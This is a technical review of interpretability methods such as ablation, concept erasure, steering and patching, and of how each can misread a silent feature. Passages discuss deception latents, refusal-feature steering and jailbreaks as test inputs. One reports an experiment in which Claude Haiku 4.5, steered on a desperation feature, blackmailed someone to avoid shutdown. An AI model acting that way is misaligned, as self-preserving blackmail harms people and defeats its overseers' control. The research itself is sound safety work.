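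That result is good evidence of what a neuron's firing means, but using random passages raises the same problem here as in detection scoring. Few random passages mention Colorado, so the test rarely checks whether a Colorado neuron misses a mention, and 95% accuracy is compatible with almost any sensitivity.

Testing the neuron on passages about Utah and Wyoming would show whether it responds to Colorado specifically or to western states in general. Passages about Colorado, chosen without looking at the neuron's activations, would show how often it fails to activate when Colorado is the topic.

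Tigges and colleagues report two further tests. In one, they replaced a neuron's activations with values predicted from its description, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. This test is more demanding than detection because the predictions have to be good enough for the model to use, but it covers the range in which the neuron fires strongly. In the other, they used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Such a description has captured something the neuron responds to, but one successful text doesn't show the description's sensitivity, which is the share of texts fitting the description that would activate the neuron.

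Tigges and colleagues argue for concentrating on strong activations because weak ones seem to do little. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero on each pass raised the model's average loss by only 2.9%. This gives some support to treating a weakly active neuron as silent, at least on ordinary text, though an average can hide large effects on rare kinds of text. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

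### Critical replies

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply that asks what texts Goodfire used, raises the BERT problem again. People want interpretability mostly for situations that nobody anticipated, so a description should predict what a neuron does on text unlike the text it was based on. The post suggests trying invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, strings that make models behave strangely, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). It offers no results, but its objection applies especially to silent neurons. If a neuron is silent on a jailbreak, the concept might be absent, or the wording might be so unusual that the old description no longer applies.

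inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tests the sparsity claim on 23 open models. The study keeps the 2.9% limit on the rise in loss and measures how many neurons each model needs on each token. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rises with size in the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families. Even if each neuron were perfectly clear, then, a larger model would use more of them at once, and a reader who checks one neuron would see a smaller part of the computation.

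Goodfire tested a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. In the 2.9% result, one expert, which handles every token, was left untouched. The model looks less sparse when that expert is counted, since inneratom-ai finds that it then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking the neurons differently lowers the figure to 12%.

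Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens into groups as when the router did. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting and would disappear on unsorted text. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and hasn't yet tested the 90% claim.

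Routing can also cause a concept to be missed. An expert's neurons do no computation on tokens the router sends elsewhere, so they are silent whatever those tokens contain. Before treating a neuron's silence as evidence, one has to check that its expert received the token.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts part of each position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward block, also called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The main reasons are that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more. If that is right, probes and SAEs that read the residual stream must deal with interference like that in the three-concept example, while a neuron's own value would be comparatively free of it.

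### Describing a neuron by what it writes

Most of these labels describe what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neurons by what they add to the residual stream. A neuron with activation f contributes

f · w

where w is a vector that training fixed. Whatever the input, the neuron can only push the stream along w, or along −w if f is negative.

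One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. An existing automatic description, written from the neuron's activations, doesn't mention the name. The neuron's values are negative on both prompts, so anyone who counted only positive values as firing would record it as silent.

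Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what w stands for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. It averages, over many positions in text, how small changes to a layer's activations affect later computation. Using this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This figure leaves out cases where a neuron's positive and negative values mean different things, because the neuron never adds both meanings on the same token.

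The reading also depends on the quality of the lens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, and released an improved version that discards poor readouts and filters out spurious words. Because the lens produces words, it may work better for "John" than for a concept with no single word, such as misleading a user by omission.

An output description gives silence a precise meaning. If f is zero, the neuron adds nothing along w on that token. This follows from the formula, so it holds for any text and needs no experiment. We can conclude much less about the concept. The text can mention many people called John while the model doesn't have to produce the name, and other neurons can write "John" when this one doesn't.

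Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. In the companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A silent neuron is not contributing, but to conclude that the model isn't using the concept, a researcher would have to account for all the other neurons that could supply it.

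## Ablation: testing whether a feature is needed

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a feature by removing the feature and measuring what changes. Unlike reading activating examples or training a probe, ablation intervenes in the model's computation. But the result depends on what the researcher replaces the feature with, and finding no effect doesn't show that the model wasn't using the feature.

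### An ablation step by step

The researcher first chooses a component to remove. It could be a latent, a neuron, a whole feed-forward block or an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention block). The next choices are a value to replace the component's activation, a set of inputs, and a metric such as the model's average loss. The researcher then runs the model on the same inputs with and without the replacement and computes

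Δ = (loss with the component replaced) − (loss of the intact model)

A large Δ suggests that the model needed the component on those inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the loss against the intact model's predictions instead of the correct answers, so Δ captures any change in what the model does, including changes in its mistakes.

The metric can mislead too. Tiwari and colleagues removed SAE latents from a model told to answer deceptively and counted how many answers flipped. They also checked that the model still answered only "True" or "False", since breaking the model could also change its answers. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way, but accuracy did not rise. The latents had been pushing the model towards "True", whatever the facts. Anyone who looked only at the number of flips might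 have wrongly concluded that the ablation had removed some of the model's deception.

### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and a researcher wants to remove this difference. Four common methods replace the activation with different values:

| Method | Replacement value | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
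| Mean ablation | The average over the chosen inputs | 4, if half the statements are true |
| Resample ablation | The activation on another input, picked at random | 6 or 2 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the smallest Δ | Found by search |

This neuron never takes the value zero, so setting it to zero is not a neutral change. On a true statement, changing 6 to 0 takes it below the value for false statements, so the model may treat the statement as unusually false. On a false statement, changing 2 to 0 may strengthen the signal that the researcher meant to remove. Zero suits SAE latents better because they are silent on most tokens.

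The mean depends on the inputs. If 90% of the statements are true, the mean is 5.6, and mean ablation hardly changes the neuron's value on true statements. If every input contains the concept, mean ablation can leave most of the feature in place. Resampling uses only values that the neuron takes on real inputs. But in this example, it restores the original value about half the time and otherwise gives the model evidence for the wrong answer.

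Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* is the loss of the information in the original activation, and *spoofing* is the harm done by false or contradictory information in the replacement. All four methods delete the same information, because none of their replacement values depends on the current input. If a method gives a larger Δ than the optimal constant does, the excess comes from spoofing.

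They measured the excess in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, Δ under optimal ablation was 11% of its value under zero ablation, 18% of its value under resampling and 33% of its value under mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured with the three older methods came from the replacement value rather than from losing the component.

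Optimal ablation can err in the other direction, making a needed feature look unnecessary. It replaces the feature's value with the constant that does the least harm on the chosen inputs. If nearly all of those inputs contain the concept, that constant may be close to the value the feature takes when the concept is present. The inputs need to include enough cases with and without the concept that no single constant works well for all of them.

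### Why ablation can't test silence directly

Zero ablation does not change a silent SAE latent, so Δ is exactly zero whether the concept is absent, another latent has absorbed it, or the latent's pre-activation was just below the cutoff.

Averaging over inputs where a latent is silent also understates its effect when it is active. Suppose removing a latent flips half of the answers on inputs where it fires. If it fires on 60% of the inputs that contain the concept, the ablation flips 30% of the answers across all inputs containing the concept. If it fires on only 10% of them, the ablation flips 5%, and the latent looks unimportant even though it matters just as much when it is active. Reporting the effect separately for inputs where the latent fires avoids this problem, but provides no information about the inputs where it is silent.

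Mean ablation and resampling can change a silent latent only by switching it on, so they test what the latent would do if it fired. This makes them a weak form of steering.

If a behaviour occurs while a feature is silent, the feature is not necessary for the behaviour on that input, and no intervention is needed to show this. For instance, Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" latent was silent on "short", but the model could still spell the word. To find out whether the model is using the concept in such a case, a researcher has to remove the concept, wherever it may be in the model, and not just the feature.

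### Erasing a concept

*Amnesic Probing* made this into a test in 2020. A researcher trains a linear probe for the concept and removes the probe's direction u, a vector of length one, from every activation vector:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

The researcher trains another probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). The rest of the model then runs on the altered activations. If the model performs worse, it may have needed the concept.

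Removing many directions can hurt a model's performance regardless of what they represent, so the study also removed an equal number of random directions. As a second control, it gave the later part of the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained that part. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. The study applied these tests to the final layer of BERT, which predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal.

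| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, broad classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

BERT's predictions clearly depended on part of speech. The probe could identify where phrases start almost as well as it could identify part of speech, but erasing that information did not hurt the predictions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors did nearly as much damage as erasing the relations. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure.

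Even the finding about phrases holds only when BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. When the study masked that word, erasing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. A property that a model doesn't need in one setting may be somewhat useful in another.

Newer methods remove less. *LIBERTy* (2026) describes LEACE as a single projection that removes all linear information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends LEACE, or a simpler method based on class averages, as more precise than INLP. *LIBERTy* uses LEACE only for concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom of a disease. Having no occupation is still a value of "occupation", so erasing that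 concept has no clear counterpart in the real world.

A researcher can investigate a silent feature by erasing the concept from the model's activations on inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. If a probe can detect the concept in those activations before erasure, some other part of them carries it. If erasing the concept harms the behaviour more than removing random directions does, the model was probably using the concept while the feature was silent.

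### Checking that the concept is gone

Many studies stop after removing a single probe direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this isn't enough with an example in which a model stores the same yes-or-no value y twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose the probe uses the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The model's accuracy drops sharply if it uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y is still present in the second coordinate. Projecting out the direction (1, 1), which is the difference between the average activations for the two values of y, would have removed both copies.

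Jiang found this problem in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In one model, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the ablation, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate after it. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would usually suggest that they didn't need the information. But removing up to 100 directions with INLP eliminated between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. On the third task, which involved nested brackets, removing 100 random directions did so much damage that only smaller removals were informative.

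In one training run of the tenth combination, erasing 23 directions was enough to reduce a new probe to chance, and the model still solved the task. This is much better evidence that the model doesn't need the information the probe detected, at least at that layer and in linear form. The pretrained models were harder to test. Erasure reduced their above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 71% and 89%, but it fully removed the information in only 4 of 16 runs across the pretrained models.

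A concept can also survive in a form that no linear probe detects. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore tested its erasure method with three kinds of nonlinear classifier. After erasure on a set of biographies, the classifiers identified gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender, while profession could still be predicted with 73% to 75% accuracy. The method came close to removing gender while keeping profession, though a different classifier might still find traces of gender.

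In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), ablating information that a probe could read did not affect the models' accuracy. The study taught language models simple operations on strings of digits, such as moving every digit one place to the left, by training 20 extra input vectors for each operation. A sparse probe then identified a small set of residual-stream coordinates that carried information about the operation at the "=" before the answer. Replacing these coordinates with their means left accuracy on the operation unchanged in all 32 cases across four models. Widening the set to as many as 256 coordinates made no difference.

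The model clearly did not need those coordinates, but it may still have needed the information in them. Ruling that out would require showing that a new probe can no longer find the information, since other coordinates or the digit tokens themselves might hold a copy.

### When either of two features is enough

Copies of the same information are one form of redundancy. Separate components can also produce the same behaviour by different routes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three simple ways for two components to combine, which respond differently to ablation:

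| Removed | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two components form an OR, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model used neither. Chen and colleagues prove that methods which start from a normal run and corrupt one component at a time cannot find every member of an OR. They find that ORs in real models typically link backup paths for the same function.

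When either A or B is enough to produce an answer (an OR), A's silence is also misleading. If A is a deception feature, B can produce the same deceptive answer while A is silent.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report an example from GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the name to the output. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads, and removing these as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

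Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone can all be the same. Their remedy is to measure each component's effect twice:

growth = (effect of removing u after removing S) − (effect of removing u alone)

Here S is the set of components already known to matter, and u is the candidate. In the OR example, with S = {A}, removing B has no effect while A is present and an effect of 1 once A is removed, so B's growth is 1. An irrelevant component has a growth of 0.

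Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed placed a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking them by the effect of removing each head alone did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The first method failed when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, so it was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

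The procedure needs only a few runs per candidate, but it has to start from a known set. Without one, a researcher might have to try every combination. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and a behaviour may have more than two routes.

### Self-repair

*Self-repair* is when other components appear to make up for one that a researcher has removed. McGrath and others named it the "Hydra effect" in 2023, after finding that later layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for the removal of earlier ones. Rushing and Nanda later traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, and part to neurons that oppose an earlier component. They thought a single explanation was unlikely.

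*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some components always oppose another component's signal, and that this opposition shrinks when the signal weakens. On this account, nothing switches on when the component is removed.

They tested four language models on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. One or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. Instead of simply deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength on a scale they call the *dose*:

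λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the core's activation on the current statement, a′ is its activation on the opposite statement, m is the midpoint between them, and v is the value the researcher sets. A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the core its value from the opposite statement. For the neuron that is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, zero ablation is a dose of −2 on a true statement, which reverses the signal, and 2 on a false one, which doubles it.

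At each dose, they measured how much a later direction r (a neuron, for example) contributed to the right answer. The contribution followed an approximately straight line:

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣ λ

The slope γᵣ is fixed. If it is negative, r is a *counterweight*, which contributes more to the right answer as the core's signal weakens. For example, with ownᵣ = 1 and γᵣ = −3, r contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. A researcher running an ablation study would measure a gain of 3 and might conclude that a backup had switched on to compensate, although r followed the same rule throughout.

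Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were *relays*, which have a positive slope and pass the core's signal on. A line fitted to three doses also predicted two doses left out of the fit, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation. A reserve that switched on only after a failure would have produced a flat line followed by a jump. The model's weights also partly predicted the size of the slope, which is further evidence that the arrangement exists before any ablation.

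The study covers one task, with the answer read at a single token, and the straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1. The researchers had picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so 68 out of 81 is weak evidence about components in general. But they found the same pattern in the GPT-2 task with names, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law and all seven were counterweights. This conflicts with the description of the backup heads as dormant. Under either description, removing a component can understate its importance. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation depended on what the removed block computed, not on how large a change the removal caused.

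Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, while its weights stay fixed. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) reports a recovery that sounds similar but follows retraining. Kapelko removed up to 50 "deception" latents at a time from DistilGPT-2, a very small language model, then trained it on deceptive statements. Its deception score recovered in each of ten cycles. This is weak evidence that deception is hard to remove, because the training would teach deceptive statements to almost any model and Kapelko did not compare the results with removing random latents. Kapelko also calculated the score from latent activations, not from whether the model's answers were false.

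### Comparing the effect with unrelated tasks

A large effect can also mislead, because the model may need the removed component for every task. Removing such a component will reduce deception, but it will also make the model worse at arithmetic and grammar. To call the component a deception feature, a researcher has to show that removing it impairs deception more than other abilities.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this for *circuits*, the sets of components that appear to produce a behaviour. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of components that seemed most important, using two methods that estimate the effect of intervening on each component without running every intervention separately. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least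 half of its examples.

*Reuse* is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* compares the damage from removing different circuits:

gap = (accuracy lost on a task by removing its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on that task by removing the other tasks' circuits)

The pairs of numbers below come from the two selection methods.

| Components | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
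|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

On most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and blocks did more damage than removing random components of the same types and number, which is the usual test. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm, because the circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks. The random control alone would have suggested separate mechanisms for addition and science questions, since it tests only whether a set of components matters more than others of its size. Finding out what the components matter for requires a comparison across tasks. Addition was a partial exception, since removing the heads and blocks found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

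Erasing a concept calls for the same comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe for part of speech may be detecting word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Removing what the probe found could then harm the model for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT, and checked the effects on five tasks. Eight of 11 checks confirmed that the effect was specific to the concept, so even a precise method needs testing case by case.

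The neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. Typically, about 96% of the neurons selected on one example were selected on fewer than half of the task's other examples. SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B were reused only slightly more than neurons. A neuron or latent can therefore matter when a model solves one addition problem but matter little in the next, which the model solves using mostly different units.

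## Steering and patching: testing whether a feature is enough

Ablation removes a feature to see whether a behaviour survives. Researchers can also use steering or patching to add the feature and see whether the behaviour appears. If it does, the feature is sufficient for the behaviour in that setting. This test works even on inputs where the feature is silent and zero ablation would change nothing, but a positive result is easy to misread.

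### Three ways to supply a feature

*Steering* adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

x′ = x + α m d

Here x is the activation vector, d is a direction of length one, m is a scale and α is the strength the researcher chooses. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting m to the feature's maximum activation, so that α = 1 adds as much of the feature as its strongest example contains.

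*Clamping* fixes latent i at a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Suppose a latent has a value of 2 on one token and is silent on the next. Steering by 5 gives 7 and 5, while clamping to 5 gives 5 on both. Clamping to 0 is the same as zero ablation.

*Activation patching* takes the new value from another input, so there is no strength to choose. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component's activation was enough to change it. Patching can also be limited to one direction v of length one:

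x_B′ = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B) v

Here x_A comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt and x_B from the Colosseum prompt. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was in x_B.

Researchers often report the result as a recovery score:

recovery = (patched output − original output) / (source output − original output)

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and a score of 1 means it moved the output all the way to its value on the source prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can fall outside this range, because a patch can overshoot that value or push the output in the opposite direction.

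In all three experiments the rest of the model runs as usual, so success means the feature is enough given everything else the model computes on that prompt. The Eiffel Tower patch produces "Paris" only because the words "is in" already lead the model to name a place.

### Keeping only the proposed set

A stricter test removes everything except the components that are supposed to be enough to produce a behaviour. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did this in a protein model by setting every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and checking whether the circuit still produced the behaviour.

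Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested whether small sets of individual neurons and attention channels were enough to produce a prediction in a model with the design of GPT-2 small. Eight components still produced the same next token when all the others at the position making the prediction were set to zero. Eight random components failed to do so on all 115 predictions. The rest of the model still ran at earlier positions, so the eight components were enough only when combined with that earlier computation.

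Eight components could produce the answer alone, but changing it by removal took thirteen. These results are compatible. In the intact model, 53 components carry 90% of the prediction, so many components that support it remain after a few are removed. The eight are probably enough alone because the keep-only test also removes the components that push away from the predicted token. The combined contribution of those opposing components is about twenty times the net total in this model.

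Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a similar test, which they describe as patching, on SAE latents. Five language models answered multiple-choice questions directly and again after writing out their reasoning. The proposed set consisted of the latents that were active at the answer position both times. In the direct run, the researchers replaced the activation vector at that position with the part that these shared latents reconstruct, and computed

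recovery = (p_kept − p_zero) / (p_full − p_zero)

where p_full is the probability of the model's answer in the intact run, p_kept is its probability with only the shared latents, and p_zero is its probability with the whole vector set to zero.

Recovery averaged 1.05, so the answer was slightly more probable with the shared latents alone than in the intact run. Wang, Wang and colleagues say this is probably because the other latents had been interfering with the answer. Their replacement also drops the SAE's reconstruction error, which could account for some of the gain.

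Random sets of active latents, equal in number to the shared ones, recovered 0.45 on average, but results differed widely between models. In the two Qwen3 models, random sets recovered between 0.07 and 0.14, which suggests that the shared latents matter more than the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, random sets recovered between 0.92 and 0.94, almost as much as the shared latents. Only about 18 latents were active there, and about 13 of them were shared, so any random 13 had to include at least eight shared ones. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence that the shared latents matter more.

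### When a feature needs a partner

A feature that the model relies on can fail every one of these tests when the behaviour also needs something else. Suppose a behaviour requires both A and B, each of which is normally 0 or 1:

output = ReLU(A + B − 1)

| Experiment | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
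| Remove A when both are present | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise A to twice its normal value | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When an output requires both feature A and feature B, raising A on a prompt without B does not produce it, and neither does keeping only A. Someone who ran only those experiments might conclude that the model doesn't use A, even though removing A eliminates the output whenever both features are present. Raising A on prompts that already contain B, or raising both features together, avoids this mistake.

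*From Approximation to Emergence* lists this kind of mismatch between the patched value and its new context as one reason a failed patch doesn't show that a variable is irrelevant. Another is that the model may spread a concept over several directions. Huang and Wang (2026) found in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* that interventions on a concept in vision-language models generally had stronger effects when they covered more of its directions.

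The last row of the table shows the opposite error. At twice its normal value, A produces the output without B, which it never does in ordinary use. So strong steering can make a feature look sufficient when it isn't.

### Strength and side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to quantify the effects of steering. It tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, the model kept most of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge at strengths between −5 and 5. Beyond that range accuracy fell sharply, and at some settings the model became unusable.

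Steering had unexpected effects even within that range. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Labelling features by their effect on those answers would therefore have misidentified the anti-abortion feature as the one about immigration. Anthropic concluded that a feature's effects need not match the contexts in which it fires. It tested only 29 features out of millions and estimated each answer from ten samples, so small differences could be noise.

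Amplifying refusal features can also damage other abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made a model more robust to harmful prompts this way, but its general capabilities suffered. As with ablation, researchers have to compare the effect on the target behavior with the effect on other tasks.

Successful steering with a direction also doesn't show that all of the direction matters. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) removed 90–99% of the dimensions of steering vectors for refusal, and the vectors kept most of their effect.

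### Pushing a refusal feature below zero

In a preliminary study from November 2025, Anthropic steered a feature downwards to explain why a model gave wrong answers. The researchers wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

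The model still seemed to represent the right answer. A "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. But the attention heads that normally bring the right answer forward often attended to the wrong one. The researchers traced this to a "refuse and redirect" feature, which fires when a user's request is harmful and the model offers an alternative. Negative steering on this feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

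This is strong evidence that the feature can control the behaviour, but negative steering isn't the same as removing the feature. An SAE-type feature is normally zero or positive, and steering can push the activations to where its value would be negative. An attention head scores each earlier token by the dot product of a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector, computed at the earlier token. In Anthropic's account, the refusal feature in the query and a "harm detection" feature in the key lower this score together. Their contribution is roughly

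−c r k

where r and k are the strengths of the refusal and harm features and c is a positive constant. With c = k = 1, a refusal strength of 3 lowers the score by 3. Setting the strength to 0 removes that penalty, but setting it to −3 raises the score by 3. If the harm feature is stronger on the correct answer, as the account implies, negative steering could actively draw the model's attention to that answer. Some of the recovery to 93% may then come from this new signal. Clamping the feature to exactly zero would separate the two effects, and Anthropic's 2024 study had already suggested zeroing a direction as a way to avoid negative values.

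The harm feature gave less consistent results. Lowering it on the correct answer did not reliably undo the problem, but raising it on the wrong answer, so that the model would avoid that option instead, brought accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many layers and features, so lowering one feature would leave the others in place. This would also explain why steering the harm feature took more layers than steering the refusal feature.

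### Clear labels and steering power

The best-labelled features are not reliably the best to steer with. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each SAE's score on SAEBench's automated test of labels with its score for steering. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

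The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' scores for label clarity and steering was 0.30. In about 65% of SAE pairs, the one with clearer labels also steered better, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence about the next token. These steered much better than latents chosen by the best earlier method, but among them the correlation between clear labels and steering disappeared. Because the comparison is between whole SAEs and relies on imperfect automated label scores, it may understate how useful an accurate label would be.

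In May 2026, Anthropic reported two features with similar labels but different roles. Both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related words. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The researchers then looked at which later features each one connects to, giving more weight to features that are often active together. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model produce the word "green". The second connects mostly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

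To see whether connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that did. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given for each feature | Average rank score |
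|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and later features | 0.381 |
| Activating examples, later features and the words it promotes | 0.355 |

Activating examples alone were barely better than guessing. The researchers had chosen features that look alike, which made the test harder than an ordinary search, and ten groups is a very small sample. Still, connections to later features supplied information that the examples lacked.

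The same method helped with features related to desperation. In a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the researchers amplified several of these features, and only one led the model to blackmail. That feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Someone who had steered with only one of the others might have concluded that desperation plays no part in blackmail.

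### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching avoids unnatural strengths when it copies a whole activation vector, since the model produced that vector itself. Copying a single direction doesn't have this guarantee. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values and then back into x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The output depends on x only through h₃. The value h₁ varies with x but is *disconnected*, because the output does not depend on it. The value h₂ could affect the output but is *dormant*, because it is always zero.

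Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out h₃ entirely. The hidden vectors are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference along v is 4/√2. Adding that much of v gives

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds completely, although the network never uses this direction to carry x. The disconnected value supplies a difference between the two inputs, and the patch turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant value. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would leave the output at 1.

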